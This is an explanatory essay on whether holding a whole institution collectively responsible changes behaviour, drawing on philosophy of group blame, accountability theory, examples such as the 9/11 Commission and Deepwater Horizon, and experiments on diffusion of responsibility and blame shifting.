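# Collective responsibility that blames no one in particular: does it change behaviour?

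## What does it mean to hold a whole institution responsible?

Holding a whole institution responsible means making it answer for a failure without singling out any of its members. For example, a cabinet resigns together, a company pays to end a prosecution, or every member of a group of borrowers becomes liable when one stops paying. People disagree about whether such measures improve behaviour.

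Holding a whole institution responsible can mean blaming no one in particular or expecting everyone in it to answer for the failure. In March 1999 all 20 members of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, resigned over a report on fraud and cronyism, according to CNNfn's *EU executive arm resigns* (1999). Their president, Jacques Santer, told journalists that no one could be singled out for blame because the resignation was collective, The Irish Times reported in *Santer shocked at report's tone and conclusions*. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a childcare benefit scandal that had done thousands of parents a great injustice. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, explained in *Statement by Prime Minister Mark Rutte on the government’s resignation* (2021) that "if the system as a whole fails, we are all responsible". Neither remark shows whether people inside such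 an institution act differently afterwards or simply feel a little less responsible.

### Accountability, liability, blame and duty

The word "responsible" covers several different things, and a measure can deliver one of them without the others.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability in the strict sense as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as having to give the explanation in front of television cameras. The forum need not impose any, but for Bovens they must be possible, or the actor is only volunteering information. He also doesn't count openness alone as accountability. A ministry that puts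 its files online has not yet given an account, because no particular forum has to examine them.

Liability is the legal duty to bear the cost of a harm. It can fall on someone who never has to explain anything, and sometimes on someone who did nothing wrong. Entity liability falls on an organisation, and so on its owners or funders. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an organisation can be a moral agent, but the political philosopher Dennis Thompson points out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that authorities can fine one either way, and that the fine can compensate and deter just as well. Most Western countries accept corporate liability in civil, administrative and even criminal law, but when Bovens surveyed them in 2007, only Norway, Denmark and Ireland extended criminal liability to central government.

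Blame, the judgement that someone did wrong, has stricter conditions. On the standard view, as Thompson sets it out, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The causal condition is either met or not, but the second can be met to different degrees, because people differ in how far they could have acted otherwise.

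All of this concerns past conduct, but responsibility can also mean having duties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a parent who must care for a child and an employee who must do a job. Groups can have duties too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) describes a forward-looking collective responsibility, which concerns what a group should do to repair a harm and prevent it from happening again, without assigning blame. For example, a minister who took office last week is not to blame for a predecessor's errors but is still fully responsible for correcting them.

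Bovens notes that officials who expect a forum to question them later will often adjust their plans beforehand. Any claim that accountability improves conduct relies heavily on this anticipation. Thompson (2014) adds, in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, that incentives are more likely to work when they attach to acts for which people could reasonably believe themselves responsible. Someone who doesn't believe they were responsible may be hurt by a penalty but learn nothing from it.

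### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute in different ways to the decisions of a modern state, so it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for a decision to any one of them. Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

A parent writes on a school trip form that her son is allergic to nuts. An office assistant types up the forms, but the teacher in charge prints the list from last year's file. The deputy head signs the plan without opening the list, and a caterer packs the lunches from it. The boy eats a hazelnut biscuit and spends the night in hospital. Several people contributed, none of them meant any harm, and each can truthfully point to somebody else.

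Thompson thinks individuals can still be to blame. In his 2017 chapter he rejects the deputy head's excuse that any other deputy would have signed too, because every possible deputy could use it and accepting it would leave no one responsible. It is also a weak excuse that she could not have known about the old file, since slips of that sort were likely and a competent person in her post would have guarded against them. Describing the outcome more precisely also helps to identify who is responsible. No one person caused the boy's injury, but one person printed the list from last year's file and one person signed it without reading it.

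Even after all this work, individual faults may not account for the whole harm, which can be far larger than anything a single person did. Thompson thinks that in disasters such as oil spills and financial crises it exceeds even the sum of those faults. This gap is much of the appeal of holding the institution responsible. Defenders of the collective approach say that it identifies someone to hold responsible without treating individuals unfairly, and that the organisation is best placed to pay compensation and carry out reforms. Thompson agrees that organisations should often pay, but he objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because its members then become either all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did. The teacher with the old file and the assistant who typed the forms correctly would then be treated alike.

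Other writers use the phrase differently. Bovens stresses how hard it is in practice for outsiders to find out who did what when an organisation's conduct comes out of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart reserve the term for cases where the collective can reasonably be held responsible and none of the individuals can. Their definition is quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. Enough evidence could solve Bovens's version but not this stronger one, though whether such cases exist is disputed in the debate about group blame. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* observes that the problem can also be forward-looking, arising when people need to act together to get something done. At the school, for example, somebody now has to fix the way the trip lists are made, but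 this may not be anyone's job.

### Three measures and three tests

Bovens lists four ways in which a forum can cope with many hands. It can hold the organisation itself to account, let the person at the top answer for everyone, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person on their own contribution. Three common measures avoid the last of these:

- Collective resignation is the simultaneous departure of a whole governing body over a failure.
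- A corporate settlement is a negotiated deal in which a company pays or reforms and the case against it ends without a trial.
- Joint liability is a rule under which each member of a group must answer for the debts or wrongs of the others.

The ways of holding a whole institution responsible look alike because none of them depends on finding the culprit. They differ a good deal in who bears the burden, whether those people could have prevented the harm, and whether anyone has to explain a particular decision.

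| | Who bears the cost? | Could they have prevented the harm? | Must anyone explain a particular decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective resignation | Every member of the governing body, by losing office | Some could; others may have run unrelated departments | Only if a parliament or an inquiry keeps asking |
| Corporate settlement | The company, and through it the owners | Managers perhaps; most small shareholders could not | Often not in public, because there is no trial |
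| Joint liability | The other members of the group | Only if they can see what a fellow member is doing and influence it | Not necessarily to the outsider, though members may demand it of one another |

When a company pays a settlement, shareholders who bought in after the wrongdoing ended may bear part of the cost, while a manager who approved the conduct may lose nothing unless the company or a prosecutor pursues that person separately. Resignations at least affect the people who held power.

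Bovens doubts that making every member answer for the whole institution prevents wrongdoing. In the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, he argues that it matters greatly whether someone was the director who ordered secret accounts, the head of finance who condoned them, or a statistician who only processed data. He thinks the collective approach suits small bodies whose members decide together, such as cabinets. One plausible reason is that a minister can object, and can resign alone if the others will not listen. Whether joint liability works also depends on whether members can influence each other. Borrowers who know each other's affairs have some means of preventing a default, while those who have never met are more like small shareholders.

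The explanation test is the easiest to overlook, because a heavy penalty looks like accountability even when nobody has explained anything. By Bovens's definition, a payment without explanation, questions or judgement is only a cost. Resignation can also stop the questions early. Thompson wrote in 2014 that the familiar ritual of a leader "taking responsibility" usually has few consequences and often cuts short the search for others who were responsible.

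Explaining a decision is different from taking the blame for it, though. The US 9/11 Commission chose not to assign individual blame, and the most prominent failure it cited was one "of imagination". It reported that agencies had not shared information, but not who had kept it back. Thompson complains that anyone who wanted to redesign those agencies could not tell which offices to change. He wants to know who decided what, and what alternatives they had, even where nobody deserves punishment.

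### What would count as a change, and what as dilution

An institution's behaviour has changed if people inside it act differently from how they would have acted without the measure. Signs of this include fewer repeat offences, earlier warnings, and different decisions when a similar choice comes up again. Apologies, payments, personnel changes and rules that nobody follows do not show it. Rutte promised this kind of change when he said that signs of trouble must lead to much faster action. An outsider could check such a promise by timing how long a complaint takes to reach someone who can act on it.

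Each of these signs can mislead. Recorded offences can fall because inspectors have stopped looking. A rise in internal warnings may mean that things are getting worse, or that staff have become more willing to speak up. An institution that has just had a scandal is at an unusually low point, so it would probably improve somewhat whatever anyone did. Comparing it with similar institutions that were not subject to the measure is therefore better evidence than comparing its own figures before and after.

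The opposite worry is dilution, in which each person does less because others share the duty. They check less, speak up less, or make more harmful choices than they would alone. Thompson expects something similar where many hands are involved, because people who bear some responsibility are then less likely to see that they do. *Research funders’ roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish research funders, raises the same concern in health care, that making a whole team responsible for putting research into practice may make it no one's task.

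Responsibility shared among several people is not necessarily smaller for each of them. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, an article about illnesses linked to lifestyle, gives the example of two assassins who independently shoot a mayor, when either bullet would have killed her. Each is fully responsible for her death. But the article also argues that people tend to treat responsibility as a fixed amount, so that finding one culprit makes the others seem less guilty. If members of an institution think about their own duties in this way, each will take "we are all responsible" to mean that they are less responsible themselves. Experiments can test whether they think this way.

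Collective responsibility can change an institution's procedures and also make each member less careful, as some invented figures show. If one teacher at the school checks the allergy list alone and catches 90 of every 100 mistakes, 10 get through. After the accident, the school makes the whole staff responsible, and two teachers now check every list. If each stays as careful as before, only 1 mistake in 100 gets through. But each might relax, knowing that a colleague will look too. If each catches only 70, then 9 get through, and the school is still slightly safer than before. If each catches only 60, then 16 get through, and the reform has made matters worse. The break-even point is about 68. These figures assume that the teachers' errors are independent. If both work from the same old file, the second check helps much less.

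Holding a whole institution responsible can also improve behaviour in one part of it and worsen behaviour in another. A company that has paid a large settlement for bribery may hire compliance staff and stop paying bribes, while engineers in another division become less inclined to report a safety fault because looking for trouble now seems to be the compliance department's job. Counting bribery cases would show the improvement but not the dilution of responsibility among the engineers.

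## Can a group be to blame when none of its members is?

In the strong version of the problem of many hands, a group can be to blame for a harm when none of its members is. Philosophers often use a puzzle about voting to argue that this really happens.

### A decision that every member opposes

Three engineers, Ines, Marek and Ruth, sit on a committee that decides whether to open a new bridge. Under its rules, the bridge opens only if the cables are sound, the foundations are firm and the barriers can stop a lorry. The members vote honestly on each condition separately, and a simple majority decides each one.

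| | Are the cables sound? | Are the foundations firm? | Can the barriers stop a lorry? | Should the bridge open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marek | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes |

Each condition passes, so the bridge opens, although all three members would have voted against opening it if asked directly. Philosophers call this mismatch the discursive dilemma. In another version, which Da Silva (2024) recounts in *Responsibility Gaps*, workers who vote this way end up with a pay cut to fund safety measures, but none of them supports the cut.

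Suppose a lorry now breaks through a barrier and its driver dies. Ruth voted against the barriers. Ines and Marek misjudged them, but they relied on test reports that any careful engineer would have trusted, and neither wanted the bridge open. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that in cases like this none of the members is responsible for the decision, so the responsibility has to lie with the committee.

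A committee can be to blame when none of its members is only if the committee itself can be responsible. The philosopher Peter French distinguishes a mere collection of people, such as the passengers on a bus, from an organisation that is more than the sum of its current members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he looks for a procedure for choosing a course of action, standards of conduct that the group enforces on its members, and defined roles that carry powers. He also points out that some descriptions fit only groups, since one person cannot disband or pass an amendment. The decision procedure matters much more than these descriptions, because a queue can double in length though no person in it can, and we don't hold queues responsible.

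In *Group Responsibility* (2019), Christian List sets three conditions for being a responsible agent. The agent must be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgement, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and have control over its choices. List thinks a well-organised company, court or state can meet them. The bridge committee plausibly does too, since it has the test reports and can refuse to open the bridge. It also accepts that all three conditions for opening the bridge hold, though no member accepts all three. That makes it hard to treat the committee's view as shorthand for what its members think.

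Pettit's real-life example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company had very poor safety standards, but the law required an individual to be liable, and nobody's legal responsibility came close to matching the harm.

Pettit's practical case for blaming groups rests on this shortfall. When an organisation does wrong, each person in it may have a partial excuse, such as ignorance, pressure from above or too little control. The members' remaining blame may then add up to much less than the act deserves, and if only individuals can be to blame, nobody answers for the rest. Pettit also thinks people would exploit this. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), he argues that they could set up organisations to do something harmful and profitable while making sure that each of them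 always had an excuse. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, quote his warning that if groups escape responsibility "the door will open to abuses". A building firm could, for example, divide a safety approval among eight departments so that none of them saw enough to object.

The point about incentives is weaker than it looks, because managers who divide up an approval to escape blame are to blame for doing that. A responsibility deficit is more convincing when nobody planned the arrangement and it developed over years through many small decisions. List, who shares Pettit's conclusion, also warns that even an undesirable gap in responsibility may have no group to fill it. If a freak coincidence causes a stampede in a town centre and neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong, there is no culprit. Anyone who blames the ferry company as a company has to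 explain how it differs from that crowd, which List tries to do with his three conditions.

### Why some philosophers blame only people

H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948. He held that people are guilty only for conduct they themselves considered wrong. Jan Narveson argued in 2002 that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility, which leaves room for talking about a group's guilt as a metaphor. R. S. Downie had supported this view in 1969 by arguing that groups make no moral choices and so cannot have moral faults.

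Lewis's fairness objection applies to blaming Ruth for what Ines and Marek got wrong. List avoids it by blaming the committee as a separate agent, which doesn't change what each member is to blame for. But Thompson points out that a penalty on a group still falls on its members. If the town dissolves the committee, Ruth loses her seat even though she was right about the barriers. So List's approach answers Lewis only as long as nobody penalises the group.

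Downie questions whether a group can choose at all. List replies that an agent need only have states that work as beliefs and goals, and the capacity to act on them. Even a thermostat qualifies in a thin sense, though it can't make moral judgements. It is still unclear what a group could control beyond what its members do, since it acts only through them. List and Pettit respond that control is just as puzzling in a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably finds this insufficient. The response shows that critics may be applying a double standard, but it doesn't explain how a group controls anything.

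Hannah Arendt, the political theorist who fled Nazi Germany, thought groups could share responsibility but not guilt. In *Collective Responsibility*, a lecture from 1968, she argued that guilt is strictly personal because it concerns what someone did, but that people can be politically responsible for things they did not do, because they belong to a community they cannot leave simply by choosing to. A new government takes on responsibility for its predecessors' wrongs in this way, and so do citizens. Arendt thought the cry "we are all guilty" in postwar Germany had mostly helped the people who were actually guilty.

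On this view the townspeople may owe compensation to the driver's family without having anything to feel guilty about. Rutte's remark that everyone is responsible when a system fails is reasonable if he meant political responsibility, but misleading if people hear it as a finding of guilt. Arendt's idea doesn't extend easily to companies, because she contrasted political membership with a business partnership, which the partners can dissolve when they like.

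### When responsibility runs out

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that Pettit concluded too quickly that there is a gap. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person can act and plan independently, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. An act contributes causally if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions sufficient to produce the outcome.

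The bridge committee cast six yes votes, two for each condition, and every one of them was decisive. If Ines had voted no on the barriers, for example, that condition would have failed by two votes to one and the bridge would have stayed shut. She couldn't know this when she voted, but she could work out that voting no on everything gave the bridge the smallest chance of opening. The same is true of Marek and Ruth. All three are then responsible, so there is no responsibility gap.

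But Ines would have had to call the foundations weak when she believed they were firm. Pettit assumes it is not reasonable to ask this of her. Braham and van Hees think it often is, since people commonly vote strategically. That may be right for a political committee, but it is harder to accept for engineers certifying a bridge, because other people will rely on what they recorded about each part. However, Ines could also have acted honestly, by pointing out before the bridge opened that all three of them wanted it shut, or by refusing to sign. A real gap would require members who had no honest way to stop a result they all opposed, and such committees must be uncommon.

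Duijf and Van De Putte examined how far this reasoning extends to other procedures in which a group votes on separate criteria. They agree that the bridge committee's kind of procedure leaves no gap if untruthful voting is acceptable, and they prove the same for every monotonic decision rule, roughly one in which a yes on any given criterion always pushes the decision the same way. Other rules can leave gaps. Suppose the committee must order single-file traffic if exactly one of the bridge's two lanes is fit for use. Marek wants to avoid that order, but whether he should call the north lane fit depends on what the others think of the south lane. Neither vote is reliably safer, so it is hard to fault him for whichever he casts.

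Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, proved a more general result about procedures with at least three possible outcomes. No procedure can guarantee all of the following:

- No single person can force any outcome they like.
- Somebody is responsible for every feature of the outcome.
- All the people who are responsible for anything are responsible for exactly the same features.

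Without a dictator, then, some choices will either leave a gap in responsibility or divide it unevenly. Their example of a gap is two friends who agreed to meet but forgot to say where. Each goes to one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither had a choice with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the failure. The bridge committee illustrates an uneven division. Ruth shares responsibility for the bridge being open, because she could have voted against the cables and the foundations too, but she isn't responsible for the finding that the barriers were strong.

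The theorem guarantees only that such cases can arise under any procedure, and they may be rare. It also counts every feature of an outcome as relevant, however trivial, although the proof doesn't need all of them. Braham and van Hees would rather divide responsibility unevenly than leave gaps, which could let culpable managers escape blame. They also see drawbacks in uneven division, since people will argue about how much more responsible one colleague is than another, and colleagues with equal votes may carry unequal responsibility. For anyone who wants behaviour to change, though, uneven division looks like an advantage. Ines and Marek should reconsider how they read barrier tests, but Ruth need not.

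Sometimes a group can't be blamed either. Stephanie Collins's *Collective Responsibility Gaps* (2018) describes a gap as a case where a particular group seems responsible at first but careful reflection doesn't support this. Her main example is the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, an area of floating plastic perhaps twice the size of the continental United States. Nobody can trace most of the fragments to a factory or a shopper, and Coca-Cola could argue that if it hadn't sold its bottles, Pepsi would have sold more of its own.

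Collins argues that the users of plastic, taken together, caused the patch. But they cannot be to blame as a group, or have a group duty to clean it up, because they have no shared procedure for weighing reasons and deciding. She takes much the same view of a lobby whose members share a goal but have no such procedure. A company like BP has one, and can be to blame provided its members can raise moral reasons for it to consider. This leaves a loophole rather like the one that worried Pettit, since a company whose procedures shut out moral objections would not itself be to blame, though the people who set up those procedures might be. It can therefore make sense to blame a cabinet or a company as a whole, but not "the industry".

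### Does group blame add to individual blame or replace it?

In principle, group blame adds to individual blame. List defends group responsibility "over and above" that of the members, and nothing in his argument excuses anyone who was careless. He allows for extreme cases in which only the group is responsible, but the bridge example suggests that the members must have done a great deal right for that to happen. The two kinds of blame also lead to different repairs. If the town blames only the committee, the engineers, Ines and Marek, may go on misreading barrier tests, and if it blames only them, the rule that opened the bridge against everyone's judgement stays in place.

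In practice, though, blaming the group can easily replace blaming individuals, partly because naming people is awkward for an inquiry. One of the 9/11 Commission's co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart".

Group blame may also be unnecessary. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, a reply to Pettit, grants for the sake of argument that companies can bear moral responsibility, but argues that no one should assign it to them, because doing so serves no useful purpose that other means could not achieve and conflicts with the values of a liberal society. A town can change the voting rule without deciding whether the committee is morally responsible. Pettit and List, however, think group blame can persuade members to give up harmful practices and teach them to act responsibly. That is a prediction about behaviour, which philosophical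 argument can't settle.

### Appointing someone to watch the structure

Thompson's answer to the shortfall in blame is to ensure that somebody can be held responsible next time. An independent investigation first separates individuals' mistakes from defects in the structure. The organisation or the government then appoints particular people to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If the structure fails again, many people may still have caused the harm, but everyone will know who should have noticed the defect.

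Thompson thinks adding a line to existing job descriptions is not enough, and wants new offices dedicated to this task. He notes the irony that this creates more hands. The bridge committee's overseer might notice that the committee's rule can produce a result that all the members reject, and require a final vote on the bridge itself.

Thompson adds in his later chapter that overseers need to be both independent and knowledgeable, and that each requirement makes the other harder to meet. People learn how an organisation really works by spending years in it and making friends there, which makes them less independent.

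Thompson applies the idea to three disasters. The 9/11 Commission recommended giving specific officials definite responsibilities, but because it refused to judge individuals, these reforms were only loosely connected to its diagnosis. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, complained that Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had not taken the threat seriously. He also thought that his office had lost some of its access to the president under the new administration. If Rice neglected her duty, the lesson is about her conduct, but if the fault lay in the office's position in the White House hierarchy, that position should be changed. Thompson attributes the commission's reluctance to judge individuals to its political make-up, and would have preferred a panel of experts and citizens with fewer party ties.

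The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was more independent and, in Thompson's view, more useful. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and eventually releasing nearly 5 million barrels of crude oil. Supervisors had ignored early warnings about equipment, but the commission also found fault with the regulator, which had the conflicting jobs of promoting drilling and policing it. The government split the agency into three parts. That removed the formal conflict, but the experts who regulate drilling still tend to come from the same circles as those they regulate. Thompson therefore supports a citizens' council of 10 to 20 members, including local residents, to work alongside the regulators. The commission also suggested such a council, but left its form open.

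In discussing the financial crisis that began in 2007, Thompson concentrates on the agencies that rated mortgage securities as safe. The banks selling the securities chose and paid the agencies, and this business brought in nearly half of the revenue of Moody's, one of the largest agencies, in the year before the collapse. An agency that refused a good rating would soon have lost the client. Thompson favours a plan under which an independent board would assign an agency to each new issue, based on the agencies' past performance. The banks would still pay, but they could no longer choose the agency. The board would also build up a record that others could use to identify the individuals in an agency who did poor work.

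An obvious worry is that the overseers would need overseers of their own, and so on. Thompson tries to avoid this by giving each body a different job. The board would choose the agencies but leave the ratings to them, and the citizens' council would work alongside the regulators without authority over them.

These cases explain the proposal better than they test it, and Thompson himself calls them illustrative sketches. The Senate adopted the plan for a ratings board, but the final law left it out. Citizens' councils existed in Alaska after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, but a bill to require them in other regions failed. So there is no record here of overseers preventing a disaster. Overseers may also lead the engineers on the committee to stop looking for defects, because spotting them is now another office's job.

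## Do people act worse when responsibility is shared?

When people share a duty, each may feel less responsible for it, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility". Experimenters have found this many times, mostly among students playing for small sums, and it seems to have more than one cause. People may think that their own choice makes no difference, find bad conduct more acceptable in a group, or expect somebody else to get the blame. Whether a group does worse than one person also depends on the task, including whether one member's good act is enough to prevent the harm or one member's bad act is enough to cause it.

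### When one volunteer is enough

Five nurses on a night shift each notice that the vaccine fridge is getting warm. One phone call to the engineer would save the vaccines, but whoever makes it will miss her break. Each would rather call than let the vaccines spoil, but would prefer a colleague to do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed situations like this as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) and linked them to diffusion of responsibility.

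Let *b* be what saving the vaccines is worth to each nurse, *c* the trouble of calling and *n* the number of nurses. A nurse who calls gets *b* − *c*. A nurse who waits gets *b* if at least one other nurse calls, and nothing otherwise. If the nurses can't talk and all behave alike, the only stable pattern is for each to call with the probability that makes calling and waiting equally good. That happens when the chance that all the others wait is *c*/*b*. Each nurse therefore waits with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and the chance that nobody calls is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

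If calling costs a fifth of what the vaccines are worth, the results are as follows.

| Nurses on the shift | Chance that a given nurse calls | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% |

With still more nurses, the chance that nobody calls approaches 20%. The nurses gain nothing on average from sharing the duty, since each can expect exactly *b* − *c*, which is what she would get by calling. Each cares as much about the vaccines in a group of five as she would alone. Telling them that the fridge is everybody's responsibility wouldn't settle which of them will call.

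Diekmann's formula assumes that every nurse would call if she were alone. The economist Pol Campos-Mercade (2020) drops this assumption in *When are groups less moral than individuals?* and shows that a group can then do better than one person. If only 30% of nurses would call if alone, those nurses know they can't count on the others, so they all call. A shift of five then saves the vaccines 83% of the time, compared with 30% for one nurse picked at random. In this model, one person does better than a group only if the share of people who would act alone is above 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)), which is about 87% for the five nurses.

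Campos-Mercade tested the idea on 378 participants in Hamburg. Each had €10 and could pay €3 to make sure that someone with nothing received €5, and one payer was enough. Participants paid 56% of the time when they decided alone, 43% when a second person could also pay, and 36% when there were three of them. If their choices were independent, the recipient would still have been more likely to get the money in a group, about 68% of the time with two potential payers and 74% with three.

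Participants also relied on each other more when they had reason to expect others to pay. Among those who had paid when alone, 69% paid in pairs if they knew that most people in their pool had been selfish, but only 52% did if they knew that most had been generous. In the generous pools, recipients did better when one person could pay than when several could.

### Bystanders

The best-known evidence is Darley and Latané's *Bystander intervention in emergencies* (1968). Each student sat alone in a room and talked with others over an intercom, until one of the others seemed to have a seizure. The other voices were recordings. Of the students who thought only they could hear the victim, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. The groups were small, with only 13 students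 each in the first and last.

These percentages are for individuals, but a victim needs only one person to help. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of acting, at least one would act about 84% of the time, which is about as often as a single bystander would. Help would probably come later, though, because students also reacted more slowly when they thought others were listening.

Campos-Mercade reports that people were less likely to help in a group in 89% of the studies reviewed by Latané and Nida (1981) and in 70% of those reviewed by Fischer and colleagues (2011). Using data from the second review, Campos-Mercade found that victims were more likely to get help from a group than from one person in 48 of 80 studies, and less likely in the other 32. They were more likely to get help from one person only where roughly 80% or more of people would have helped alone. Philpot and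 colleagues (2020) studied surveillance footage from several countries and found that, on average, people in need were more likely to get help from larger groups.

As with the school's allergy list, sharing a duty among more people can improve safety even if each person does less, as long as one person can carry it out for everyone, for example by raising an alarm.

### When one bad act is enough

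Some shared decisions work the other way round, and a single bad act ruins the result. The economists Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, created one of these in Bonn with 252 participants, mostly students. People who decided alone could take €10 and have a mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. They had seen a video of the killing. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice. Anyone who agreed to the killing got €10, and all eight mice died if even one person agreed. A group member was pivotal, meaning that their choice alone decided the outcome, only if the other seven all refused. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

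Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% agreed to the killing of mice, compared with 58.6% of those in groups of eight. All the mice in the groups died, mostly because a group could save them only if all eight members refused, rather than because responsibility was shared. If group members had refused as often as people on their own, all eight would have refused less than 1% of the time, so nearly all the mice would have died anyway. The evidence that people behaved differently is the gap of about 13 percentage points, which is only just statistically significant.

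A second experiment gives firmer support. Participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer, and in groups of eight one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. Among people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups. Participants chose again after the groups learned that their donations had failed. The selfish share rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among people who decided alone. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility could get worse in an organisation whose staff have seen their good conduct make no difference.

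In both experiments, participants who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal chose selfishly more often. They may have adopted that belief as an excuse, but Falk and colleagues also asked 87 uninvolved observers, who had nothing to excuse and made similar predictions. Participants greatly overestimated their influence. The real chance of being pivotal in the first charity round was about 0.2%, so they would probably have behaved even worse if they had been better informed. But about 18% of those who were sure that they couldn't save the mice still refused the money.

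When group members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices, the share who chose selfishly rose to 72.1%. Once someone had cancelled the donation, nearly everyone after them took the €10. In the first round, those who chose first were no more selfish than people deciding alone, perhaps because nobody wanted to be the one to cancel the donation. In the second round, though, 76.7% of them took the money.

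At least one similar experiment found no effect. Campos-Mercade cites a study by Bartling and Özdemir (2017) in which participants could pay for leprosy surgery in India. Those in groups were no less likely to donate. Bartling and Özdemir suggest that if the social norm is strong enough, people may not use the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway.

### When company makes it acceptable

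People can also behave worse with others even when each of them could prevent the harm. Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017), in *Partners in Crime*, showed this with 197 students in Spain. A receiver picked one of ten options without knowing the payoffs. A sender, who did know them, chose between two messages. One led to €10 for each of them, and the other to €3 for the receiver and up to €17 for the sender. The researchers varied the sender's profit to measure how much extra money each sender needed before choosing the selfish message.

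In some games two senders chose separately, without talking, and the selfish message went out only if both picked it. Either sender could therefore protect the receiver, yet senders in pairs asked for €1.40 less than those who decided alone, a large gap given that the average across all the games was €3.28. The gap was about the same whether the selfish message was a lie or an unwelcome truth.

Behnk and colleagues think this happens because a partner changes what seems acceptable. Participants rated the selfish message as more acceptable when there were two senders, and so did the receivers, who had nothing to gain from excusing it. Senders in pairs also reported less guilt. A partner who shared the profit but had no say in the message had no such effect. The published version, *Shifting normative beliefs*, adds that participants' beliefs about what others would do did not change. The evidence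 is limited because only 39 senders decided alone and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the direction they expected.

This would mean that taking part in a decision weakens a person's sense of duty more than merely profiting from it does. A board member who votes with eleven others for something dubious may be more prone to this than an employee whose bonus depends on the result.

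Two other findings suggest that something besides a lack of influence is involved. In *The bystander effect in an N-person dictator game* (2013), people were less willing to help when others could help too, even when they could talk to one another or make their choice depend on what the others did. Boston College describes an experiment in which 73% of people who decided with a partner cheated in a raffle, compared with 54% of those who decided alone. Hristina Nikolova, one of the researchers, thinks people cheat together partly because it helps them bond.

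In *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), Leib and colleagues pooled 87,771 decisions from tasks in which people could cheat together. People lied more as a task went on, when their partners lied, when the rewards were higher, and when the lies hurt nobody else. The last result is a reason to be careful about applying these figures to companies, where a false safety report can hurt many people.

Groups don't always behave worse than individuals. Behnk and colleagues mention an experiment by Sutter (2009) in which groups lied less than individuals when they expected the other side to believe them. In another, by Cason and Mui (1997), groups divided money less selfishly than individuals did, although later researchers have criticised it.

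### When somebody else gets the blame

People who behave well partly because they fear punishment may try to pass a decision on to someone else. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested this in Zurich with groups of four. One player could split 20 points equally, or keep 9, give a partner 9 and leave the other two with 1 each. This player could also let the partner choose. In some games, one of the other two could then give up a point to deduct up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

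Players who made the unfair choice themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If they handed over the choice and the partner was unfair, they lost only 1.31, while the partner lost 3.96. Players foresaw this, since 56% handed over the choice when they could be punished, compared with 17% when they could not. In a version with ten rounds, they handed it over more often as they gained experience. Players could also shift some blame to a die. Those who let it decide lost 2.98 points if it picked the unfair split, compared with 4.64 if they chose that split themselves.

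But the unfair split was hardly more common as a result. When punishment was possible, 63% of groups got the fair split if players couldn't hand over the choice, and 61% if they could. Blame had moved to the partners, who knew they could be punished too, and most of them chose the fair split. Without punishment, 35% of groups got the fair split if players couldn't hand over the choice, but only 20% if they could. Each version of the game had only about 35 groups, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

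People can also blame someone who had no chance of preventing the harm. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, reports that people punished an intermediary who could only choose between two unfair outcomes, and were more lenient towards the person who had put the intermediary in that position. But Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, found that when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more heavily, because of the way the spokesperson delivered the news.

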